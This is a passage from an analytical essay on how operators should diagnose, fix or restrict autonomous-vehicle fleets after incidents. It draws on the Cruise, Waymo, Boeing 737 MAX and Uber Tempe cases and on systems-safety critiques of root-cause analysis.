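The table's answers are partly guesses, and engineers can test some of them by replaying the event in simulation with one condition changed. For the Cruise crash, they could tell the software that the impact was frontal and change nothing else. If the simulated car stays where it is, the side-impact error was necessary for the drag. In a second run, they could keep the error and correct the map to see whether the car would still have pulled over. If they changed both at once, they could not tell which one mattered.

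Engineers can also learn from changing the trigger while keeping the suspected cause. They could remove the Nissan's collision from the simulation and have the pedestrian run back instead, as in Koopman's example. If the autonomous car still hits her, its weakness extends well beyond one freak accident.

On the morning after the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, proposed a different simulation, to test what the Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position. According to Luu's notes, he thought this "might be quite powerful". The simulation might have shown that a Cruise car would not have hit the pedestrian, but it could not have explained why the Cruise car dragged her.

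A simulation is less reliable the earlier it departs from the logged events. The log records only what happened, so if the simulated car brakes five seconds before the impact, the result depends on assumptions about how everyone else would have responded. Simulating a stopped car that stays stopped requires far fewer assumptions.

### Comparing versions and searching other events

Engineers can also run the same log through earlier versions of the software. If one version behaves correctly and the next does not, a change between them is probably responsible. Waymo's school-bus report limits the defect to software in service between 20 August and 5 November 2025, so its engineers could start by checking what was new in August.

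When a release contains many changes, engineers can find the one that causes a fault by building a version with half of the changes, checking whether the fault appears, and repeating the process with the half that contains it. With 100 changes, this takes about seven tests. The method works only if the changes can run separately and one of them causes the fault on its own. A retrained neural network, for example, is a single change that can't be divided this way. If every earlier version behaves just as badly, no recent change introduced the fault, and the design has probably always lacked something.

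The last step is to look for the same condition in other events. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary closing the agency's Cruise investigation, describes such a search. Cruise identified 2,759 reports about how its cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after a collision. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Only five involved a collision with one, and three of those caused an injury.

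Investigators can't learn much about a cause from five collisions. The suspected condition may be far more common than collisions, since a car can lose track of a person a few feet away many times without hitting anyone. Investigators who search for every time a car lost track of someone will find those harmless cases and can learn what they have in common. They can also check whether losing track of a person makes a collision more likely, which they cannot do if they look only at the crashes.

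### Why Exponent found no failure

Exponent reported finding no hardware or software failure in the car that dragged a woman along a street. Engineers say a component has *failed* only when it does not do what its specification requires. Koopman explains the finding as a *functional insufficiency*, a term he takes from ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of intended functions. A system has a functional insufficiency if it works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

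The Cruise car's lidar could work properly and still miss much of the pedestrian, because the car's own body blocked the view of the area where she was. The collision detector relied on tracking information from just before the impact, and that information was poor. It therefore registered a side impact, and the car made the pullover that its designers intended after a side impact. Every component could have met its specification. (The map did contain an error, which Exponent presumably classed as a fault in the data.)

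A functional insufficiency is easy to miss because the unit passes its tests. A mechanic can check every sensor and a programmer can compare the code with its specification, and neither will find anything wrong. Operators should therefore be wary of concluding from a clean inspection that an incident was bad luck. Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet in service partly by calling the crash an "edge case" and an "extremely rare event". The crash may well have been rare, but every car in the fleet had the design that produced it.

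A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the design, so every machine with that design shares it, which supports part of the case for acting on the whole fleet. But it is harder to correct quickly than a failed part. Engineers can restore a failed part to what the specification requires, whereas here the specification itself is inadequate and somebody has to work out what the machine should do instead.

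### What the recall left unchanged

Cruise filed a recall for 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023, according to NHTSA, although Koopman gives the date as 2 November. The recall covered only what a car does after a collision. The old software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, such as after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

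Exponent's analysis, which Cruise published in January 2024, covers much more. As Koopman reports it, the analysis includes these shortcomings:

- The system did not consider that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian, although its own predictions were consistent with a collision.
- The car did not brake when she entered its lane, when it could still have avoided her.
- The software classified her only intermittently in the last two seconds, and correctly for the last time 0.3 seconds before the impact.
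- A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the event. The software detected them briefly after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them.

Exponent said the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might come back into its lane contributed to the crash. Koopman adds that the car more than doubled its speed while she was walking through its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. As NHTSA describes it, the recall did not address any of this pre-impact behaviour.

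Cruise was still right to make this change without waiting for Exponent. The drag was the part of the crash that Cruise could most easily prevent, and a car that has just hit a pedestrian should almost always stay where it is. But the update left other ways for a car to hit a pedestrian. The effect of this on the road is unknown, because Cruise had stopped driving by then and later closed its business. In January Cruise also said it had updated the software to address "the underlying issues", but it did not list them.

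The pullover may have been a response to an earlier problem. Stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic in San Francisco, and the company was heavily criticized. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have led designers to make cars clear the road quickly after a collision. He offers no direct evidence for this, but if he is right, an attempt to keep streets clear contributed to the dragging. The November update would then have brought back some of the blocking, which is much less harmful than dragging someone.

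### Whether a quick fix ends the search

The claim that a fix removes the pressure to look further is important to this case, because if it were false, an operator could install a quick fix and continue the diagnosis. In an invented example, a shared fault causes one event every five days, and diagnosis takes 30 days. Ignoring regressions, a quick fix would end half of the events, and a fix based on the diagnosis would end all of them.

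| What the operator does | Events in the first year |
|---|---|
| Waits for the diagnosis, then fixes the fault | 6 |
| Installs a quick fix and keeps looking | 3 |
| Installs a quick fix and stops looking | 36.5 |

On these figures, the operator should change the software now and keep looking for the cause. Waiting is better only if the quick fix would end the search or slow it down, which it could do by making the behaviour rarer and so harder to study. If diagnosis took 60 days after a quick fix instead of 30, the first two options would each result in six events. Any regressions the quick fix caused would also count against it.

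The Cruise case gives mixed evidence on whether a fix ends the search for a cause. NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the company's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, but closed it in January 2025 because of a recall about behaviour after collisions and because no Cruise software remained in use on public roads. However, Exponent's analysis came out more than two months after the recall, so the update did not end the search. Much of the pressure to continue came from California, which had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because the company had not properly disclosed the drag.

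Pressure to investigate can also fade without any fix. According to Luu's notes, Cruise's leaders closed the emergency "war room" on the evening of 3 October, less than a day after the crash, and some employees later expressed concern. An operator that wants both speed and a full diagnosis would do better to assign people to the inquiry before it releases the quick fix, and keep them there afterwards.

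### The objection that diagnosis takes too long

The main argument against diagnosing first is that the rest of the fleet may repeat the incident while engineers investigate. A Waymo crash on 8 May 2026 illustrates both sides. According to AutoSpies, a car news site that summarised recall filing 26E087, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and the Waymo car stopped when they signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times also reported that the car had followed the officer's directions before its view of the officer was temporarily blocked.

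The car had recognised the officer's signal and obeyed it, but it needed to treat the order to stop as still in force when it could no longer see the officer. Someone who saw the car drive into the intersection might have concluded that it could not recognise hand signals. Engineers who accepted that would have trained the software on more pictures of police officers, which would have done little to correct the fault.

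The Cruise crash involved a similar weakness. Koopman writes that once the Cruise car lost track of a pedestrian only a few feet away, it behaved as if it had "forgotten" her. The two companies use different systems, and nothing shows that the faults had the same technical origin. But in both cases the car acted as though it no longer had to account for a person once its sensors had lost them. A search for that condition could find cases that a search for police officers or for pedestrians under cars would miss.

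The correction was slow, however. Waymo began installing updates in mid-September, about 130 days after the crash, and finished on 6 November, 182 days after it. It filed the recall on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, wrote that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. If the cause was in the shared software, thousands of cars could have made the same mistake during those months.

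Diagnosis accounts for only part of the delay. Waymo also had to write and test the change, and then installation took about seven weeks. The public accounts do not give the date engineers identified the cause. The engineers may have known it within days and spent the summer deciding how long a car should obey an officer it can't see. A car that waits too long would block an intersection that police are trying to clear. AutoSpies attributes the late recall partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

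Other diagnoses were much faster. Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole* dates the utility-pole crash to 21 May 2024. Waymo had updated all 672 vehicles by 6 June, 16 days later. Cruise issued its recall 36 days after its crash, and Airbus took 29 days to order its rollback. The pole was probably an easier problem, because engineers could raise the damage score for poles and add a road edge to the map. Finding a cause therefore doesn't normally take six months, though that is a realistic time when the machine needs a new ability.

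### Diagnosing while the fleet is restricted

The usual reply to the objection is that the operator can restrict the fleet while investigating, which makes each day of diagnosis less risky. If the restriction stops the events completely, the fault puts nobody at further risk while the operator looks for the cause.

Waymo temporarily kept its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026 while it investigated a series of incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six in Phoenix, in which cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps, and seven in the San Francisco area. The day after Cruise's 2023 crash, by contrast, the company's safety and engineering teams raised the question of grounding the fleet, but the chief executive and chief operating officer refused. Cruise's cars continued to carry passengers until California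 suspended the permits three weeks later.

A restriction gives engineers time, but it doesn't guarantee that they use it well. Waymo attributed the freeway incidents to cars that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. A car that recognises the zone but drives in anyway needs different priorities, while one that doesn't recognise it needs better perception. The "and/or" may mean that both faults occurred, or that Waymo had not worked out which fault caused which incident.

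Waymo finished its update in late June and, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, resumed freeway service during the summer. Its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. These incidents may have had a new cause, but if the cause was the same, Waymo lifted its restriction before it had finished the diagnosis.

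Restrictions also work better for faults that occur in known places. Waymo knows where the freeways are and can keep its cars off them. It can't predict where police officers will direct traffic, because a crash or signal failure can bring them to any intersection. To rule out a repeat of the 8 May crash, Waymo would have had to stop driving in cities or have its cars ask for remote assistance whenever they encountered an officer in the road.

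## The case for restricting operation first

Restricting operation first lets an operator act quickly and still find the cause, whereas it would have to choose between them if the fleet kept running as before. Advocates of this approach would keep the units out of situations where the fault appears, and use the time to diagnose it and test a correction properly.

A restriction also requires less knowledge than a fix. Engineers need to know why a car responds badly to floodwater before they can change its response, but they only need to know where and when roads flood to keep it away.

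How much this helps depends on how many events the restriction prevents. In the earlier invented example, with an 80 per cent probability of a shared cause, fixing the fleet at once avoided 2.4 events and added 0.5 through a possible regression. If a restriction prevents 90 per cent of the events, the immediate fix avoids only 0.24 and still adds 0.5, so the operator should wait for the diagnosis. If the restriction prevents only half of them, the immediate fix avoids 1.2 events and is better than waiting. The two choices are equally good when the restriction prevents about 79 per cent.

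### How much of the fleet's work to stop

Restrictions range from a few streets to every unit of a type:

| What the restriction covers | Example |
|---|---|
| A few streets during an emergency | No-entry zones that California officials can order |
| Certain roads in certain weather | Faster roads at risk of flooding (Waymo, April 2026) |
| One type of road | Freeways (Waymo, May and November 2026) |
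| A city or state | Service in Georgia and Texas (Waymo, May 2026) |
| Every unit of a type | The Boeing 737 MAX (March 2019) |

No-entry zones are the smallest of these restrictions. According to Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials in California can tell operators to keep autonomous vehicles out of an area for as long as an incident lasts, and vehicles already inside have to leave.

California has also made it easier to restrict part of an operator's service. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that let it impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet. In 2023, by contrast, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether.

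Withdrawing a tool or permission from an AI agent, such as the ability to delete files, is equivalent to closing one type of road to autonomous vehicles. AI laboratories have also paused whole models.

A narrow restriction disrupts service less than grounding the whole fleet, but it requires knowledge that grounding does not. The operator needs some idea of which conditions bring out the fault, and has to recognise those conditions before a car meets them.

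### The flooded road of 20 April 2026

The flooded-road recall followed one event involving one empty car. On 20 April 2026, the car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo, it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. Waymo described the defect as the possibility that its cars would slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

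Waymo therefore knew on the first day that the car had detected the water. It lacked a better rule for what a car should do next, and such a rule is hard to write because a car that stops in a fast lane for every large puddle also creates a danger. That day the company instead added restrictions at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, and applied them to all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation. Four days later the Safety Board decided on a recall. When Waymo filed its report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy.

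This was about as fast as a response can be, and it did not require guessing what was wrong with the software. But the restriction proved too small. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Either the weather controls had missed some floods, or the fault also appeared on roads that the April restriction did not cover. Either way, the remedy was a larger restriction, and Waymo went from avoiding certain roads in certain weather to stopping service in two states.

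A weather-based restriction depends on the forecast. Rain can flood an underpass within minutes, and maps and regional weather warnings may not show the flooding. To be safe, the operator has to stop cars in many places that stay dry.

### Freeway construction zones, April to June 2026

Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing a different problem the day of the flood. According to Waymo, its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

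Road crews had planned these closures, so better information about them was a sensible first measure. It could do little to help when a closure was missing from the schedule, or when a car had the information and entered the roadworks anyway.

The April restriction did not keep Waymo's cars off freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. It may have ended by mid-May, or it may never have applied there.

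On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it. The Phoenix cars had instead passed ramp signs. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo in a San Francisco construction zone that month, told CBS News that he saw signs, lights and police ahead, "and it sped up".

The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed", as the restriction-first position recommends. The pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo named two possible faults in the first version of its recall report, one in priorities and one in recognition, and it still named both in July, after the software was ready.

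On 16 June, Waymo began installing a software update meant to help its cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight against other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. The update also improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles in these zones. Outside the software, Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

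Because the remedy addressed both recognition and priorities, it might cover the fault without Waymo having to establish which of the two had caused each event. That makes sense if both contributed, but it also means that having a remedy does not show that the company had found the root causes, which was its condition for going back.

### When the cars returned to freeways

Sources disagree about when the restriction ended. Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, 37 days after the committee's decision and four days before the last vehicles had the new software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July. Freedom Bunker dates it to 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

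Both dates could be right if "freeway operations" in the federal report includes driving without passengers or with employees on board, which a company can do for weeks before it offers the routes to the public. News outlets were writing about rides that people could book. Waymo gave its regulator the June date, so it is the better date for the end of the restriction. If Phoenix did come first, Waymo staged the public return by city, as a cautious operator would stage new software.

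### The incidents of October and November 2026

The incursions began again about three months after the cars returned to freeways. Eight occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to Rivers, none caused a collision or an injury.

On 6 November, Waymo imposed a narrower restriction that left some freeway driving in place, rather than immediately taking its whole fleet off freeways as it had in May. Three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November despite this restriction.

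Accounts of that week are hard to reconcile. The DMV's order cites three cars that drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The department's spokesperson dated this to 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, and Potter (2026) gives the same date in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, places it "last week", which fits 9 November but not 5 November.

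Two readings would reconcile these dates. Burlingame may be among the eight incidents up to 6 November, which would explain why Waymo acted on that date, a day after Burlingame. Another three cars would then have entered closed lanes on the 9th. Or the three cars at Burlingame may be the three of 9 November, in which case the spokesperson gave the wrong date. That would explain why the DMV's order of 11 November, according to Freedom Bunker, called Burlingame the latest in a series. The total is eleven incidents on either reading.

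On 6 November, in a separate event unrelated to construction, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using patrol cars to hold back traffic so that debris could be cleared. A driverless Waymo went past the stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars. Several officers had to block it with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder.

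A restriction confined to construction zones would not have prevented this incident, because no map or schedule lists a traffic break. There is no evidence that it had the same cause as the closed-lane incidents, but in both cases a car treated part of the freeway as open when people had closed it.

### California's order and the second recall

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. It said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. According to KQED, a DMV spokesperson said the incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the events of 18 May. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

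The order has no end date. CBS News reports that Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and the DMV will then review the corrections. In May, Waymo set itself the condition of satisfying its own committee that it had addressed the causes, but now it has to show an outside body how the cars behave.

Waymo filed the second freeway recall, 26E086, on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the company's driving system, while the June recall covered 3,871 with the fifth generation only. The company was still working on the software, according to The Straits Times. The interim remedy was to restrict operation, as in the flood case, a comparison Rivers also makes.

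Between April and November, Waymo restricted freeway driving four times. The 19 May restriction covered every freeway market and lasted more than a month, and no source reports a driverless Waymo in a freeway construction zone in that time. The restriction worked while it was in force, but the remedy that followed did not end the incursions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 to March 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a fleet that nobody restricted. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had reported too high an angle of attack, and a flight-control function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. On every 737 MAX, MCAS acted on a single sensor's reading.

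The technical cause soon became clear. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency order that described how a false reading could push the nose down. It required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots how to recognise the problem and cut power to the motor moving the tail. Boeing began preparing a software change while the aircraft kept flying.

In early December the FAA completed a risk assessment, which a committee of the US House of Representatives published a year later. The agency estimated that unless MCAS was corrected, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime.

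That forecast covered several decades and thousands of aircraft that Boeing had not yet built. Fewer than 400 were in service that winter. For those aircraft, over the few months until the software was ready, the forecast implies only a few percent chance of another crash. Someone who trusted the figures could have thought it reasonable to let the fleet keep flying, even though the full forecast sounds like an obvious reason to ground it.

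On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had cut power to the motor but could not move the tail surface enough by hand. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the type on 13 March, after most other countries had done so.

Two crashes in less than five months suggest the near-term risk was much higher than the forecast implied. The assessment had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within seconds. The new instructions were meant to limit the danger until a fix was ready, but they depended on pilots performing a difficult procedure while the aircraft was already diving. They did not reduce the number of flights on which the fault could appear.

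A partial restriction would have been difficult to design. A robotaxi operator can keep its cars off freeways, but an angle-of-attack sensor can fail on any flight, in any weather. In practice, the FAA could either ground the type or accept the risk.

The case also supports restriction because testing may reveal other faults while the fleet is grounded. In June 2019, during the grounding, FAA pilots in a simulator found another way the flight-control computer could push the nose down, and Boeing had to redesign more of the software. If the FAA had approved the original update that spring and left the fleet flying, the second problem might have stayed in service. The grounding in the United States lasted 20 months, far longer than anyone planned in 2018.

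### The cost of lost service

Objections to restricting operation usually begin with the loss of service. When robotaxis are kept off freeways, riders mostly lose time. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that trips may take longer without highways, and that riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow trips before Waymo gained approval to use highways. Engadget adds that the ban could change which routes the cars can take and what a ride costs compared with Uber or Lyft.

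These drawbacks are real but small compared with grounding the fleet. Waymo said it was still serving more than half a million trips a week on surface streets after the November order. An operator that can stop using one type of road and keep most of its business has little reason to resist a short restriction.

The loss matters more when a restriction must cover a whole city or fleet, as Cruise's would have in October 2023. It also grows with time, and the operator cannot know at the start how long the diagnosis will take. A company therefore has a reason to choose the smallest restriction it can defend and to lift it as early as possible. This may help explain why Waymo did less on 6 November than it had in May.

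### Whether human drivers would do worse

A more serious objection is that restriction could cause more injuries than it prevents. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, each passenger who takes an ordinary taxi instead faces a higher risk. Potter reports Waymo's claim that, over the same distance, its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer serious ones.

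If the first figure is right, human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. Grounding a fleet that safe would then reduce injuries only if the fault had raised the fleet's injury-crash rate to more than 5.6 times its normal level, assuming every passenger switched to a human driver. Few faults are that bad, so on this argument an operator should almost never ground a fleet as safe as Waymo says its own is.

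The argument is much weaker against a narrow restriction. If the fault appears in only 2 per cent of the miles, the operator can give up those miles and keep the rest. The restriction then reduces injuries if the fault has raised the fleet's overall rate by more than about 9 per cent, which is 2 per cent of the extra 4.6 crashes that human drivers would have for each one of Waymo's. (This assumes that crashes are otherwise spread evenly over the miles.)

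The figures are also a poor guide to freeways. Waymo's cars began using freeways only in November 2025, CBS News reports, so surface streets presumably account for most of the miles behind the comparison. Freeways normally have no pedestrians or cross-traffic, so people crash less often per mile there, and a robotaxi has less room to improve on human drivers. When freeways are restricted, many passengers also stay in the same robotaxi and take a slower route, so most don't switch to human drivers.

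The general claim has support beyond the company's word. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. But a falling average is weak evidence about a rare event with severe consequences. The eleven incidents of October and November added nothing to the injury figures, but any one of them could have killed several road workers. Those workers had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi, so a benefit to passengers does not compensate them for the risk.

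### Restrictions that are too narrow or end too soon

The hardest objection to answer is that an operator that restricts first does not yet know the cause, so it has to base the limits on the events it has seen. Waymo's record illustrates the problem. In April, Waymo responded to missed ramp signs in Phoenix, but in May its cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. After it responded to a flood on a faster road, its cars entered flooded streets in two states. The restriction of 6 November failed within three days. Each response was reasonable given the events so far, but depended on the next event resembling them.

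Restriction therefore still requires a rough diagnosis of the fault, though its supporters sometimes imply otherwise. An operator can make up for a poor diagnosis by restricting more, whereas installing the wrong fix on more cars doesn't help. Keeping the cars off all freeways, for example, protects road workers there whether the cars misread signs, cones or priorities.

This suggests starting with a broad restriction and narrowing it as engineers rule out explanations. After the Phoenix events, for example, Waymo could have kept its driverless cars off every freeway until it knew whether the cause was a Phoenix map, a type of sign, or the way all its cars handled roadworks. That could have prevented the seven incursions of 18 May, though rides in several cities would have been slower for a month. The judgement is easier in hindsight, since Waymo could have restricted all freeway driving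 and then found that the cause was an error in one local map.

Deciding when to lift a restriction is at least as difficult. A fleet that stays off freeways has no incursions there, but it also stops encountering freeway construction zones, so engineers lose evidence of whether new software works. Simulation and supervised driving can partly replace that evidence. Waymo said in November that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a car enters a closed lane. These tests cover far fewer miles than a commercial fleet does, and engineers need statistics to decide how many miles without an incursion should count as proof.

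The operator also loses fares every day a restriction continues, which gives it a reason to lift the restriction early. Waymo's committee lifted its own restriction after 37 days, and the cars were entering closed lanes again by October. California's regulator has the opposite incentive, because it loses no fares during a ban but would take the blame for another incursion. According to Potter, the DMV has given no timeline for its review.

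## The case against looking for a single root cause

Some safety researchers reject operators' usual assumption that an incident has a cause they can find and remove. They argue that accidents come from several conditions acting together, often while every part of the system works as designed. In their view, investigators who name one of these conditions as the root cause have simply chosen to stop looking there.

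### Where an inquiry stops

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on accidents in medicine and other hazardous work, the physician Richard Cook calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. Hospitals, transport systems and power plants have many layers of defence, so one fault rarely gets through them all. An accident happens when several small faults coincide, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Cook attributes the search for a root cause to a social need to blame something specific.

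If every fault was necessary, as Cook holds, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. He argues that fixing whichever is easiest would still do little to prevent the next one. The faults in a system change constantly, so an identical accident was already very unlikely. The next accident will involve a different combination of faults, and a remedy for the last one mostly makes the system more complicated.

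This answer is less convincing for a fleet than for a hospital. Cars running the same software share its faults until the next release and meet similar situations every day. Removing even one necessary condition is worthwhile when an incident recurs as often as it did in Austin, where Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, criticizes inquiries that stop at the person nearest the accident. He argues that a mistake by a pilot or driver should be the start of an investigation, because people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and focus of attention. An investigator who already knows the outcome will find the person's decision foolish, and has to work out why it seemed reasonable beforehand.

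MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* gives an example from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railway workers died while coupling trains by hand. Railway managers blamed the workers' errors. The death rate fell once the government outlawed the practice. The workers may well have made mistakes, but the managers had stopped at a cause they could fix only by having more careful workers.

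Software engineers also have reasons to stop investigating early. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post about failures in web services, suggests that engineers are uncomfortable discussing mistakes and want to get the investigation over with. Some failures are too complex for anyone to keep in mind at once.

### Leveson's accident model and investigation method

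Leveson set out an alternative in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*. Her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a program, a driver, a manager, a regulator or anything else that directs something and gets information back about it. Each controller bases its actions on a model of what it controls. An accident can happen because that model is wrong, or because two controllers take actions that are safe separately but dangerous together.

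The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a related method for finding hazards in advance, states that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) therefore urges engineers to limit how the whole system behaves, instead of concentrating on the reliability of its parts.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method for investigating accidents that follows from STAMP. In outline, investigators:

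1. State the hazard, meaning the dangerous condition that the system should have prevented.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. Establish what each controller was responsible for, what it knew and what it did.
4. Explain why each action seemed right at the time.
5. Decide what must change at each level.

The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* call the belief in a single root cause "root cause seduction". This belief gives investigators an illusion of control, and they then fix one symptom after another while the process that produces the symptoms continues.

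Some researchers who take a systems view disagree with each other. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) disputes the work of Erik Hollnagel, another prominent critic of traditional accident analysis, and argues that his description of current safety practice bears little resemblance to what engineers do.

### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records:

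| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
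| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of this time and hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB did not use CAST, but its report contains most of what a CAST analysis needs. The hazard could be defined as a test car being on course to hit a person with nothing to stop it in time. This definition follows MIT OpenCourseWare's instruction to students to describe the state of the whole system rather than the behaviour of one component. Defining the hazard as software that misclassifies pedestrians would have given investigators little reason to look beyond the software.

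In the control structure, the software drove the car, and an Uber employee called a vehicle operator supervised it. Supervisors oversaw the operators, and managers decided how the company tested its cars. Arizona allowed the tests on its roads, and NHTSA issued national guidance.

**The software.** Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not work out where she was going. It also had no provision for pedestrians who meant to cross away from a crosswalk. By the time it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. (The limit was 0.71 g, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road.)

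The software then suppressed all braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make a car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the system sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. This was intended behaviour, like the pullover that Koopman describes in the Cruise crash. The system reported no faults during the trip.

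The Volvo came from the factory with an emergency braking system that could brake for pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Both systems used the same radar frequencies, and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

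The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it.

Dekker would ask why watching television seemed acceptable to the operator. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and research cited by the NTSB finds that people get worse at monitoring a machine the less often it fails. She broke a rule against using phones, but she was not the only one. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking it in the previous year, even though supervisors rarely checked the videos from the cameras facing the operators.

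Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's managers put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and the other to log events. After a new tablet made logging easier, they removed the second employee, which allowed the company to run more cars. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also in charge of safety, but had no experience in safety management.

Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with an operator in the car. NHTSA invited companies to submit assessments of their own safety, but did not require or evaluate them.

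Delaying braking, disabling the Volvo system and removing the second employee each solved a practical problem but also made the car more dependent on the one remaining operator. Uber's head of operations was responsible for safety alongside other duties, and the company had no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of its road tests. STAMP is meant to expose how separate decisions like these interact.

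Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the NTSB report. Cook would be suspicious of such a judgement made after the event. In this case it is more than hindsight, because Uber trained its operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

### What a software fix would have reached

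After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and made changes at several levels. The NTSB report makes it possible to separate those that software could achieve from the rest:

| Condition | Could a software fix reach it? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The system forgot her path and did not expect her to cross | Yes | Uber corrected both |
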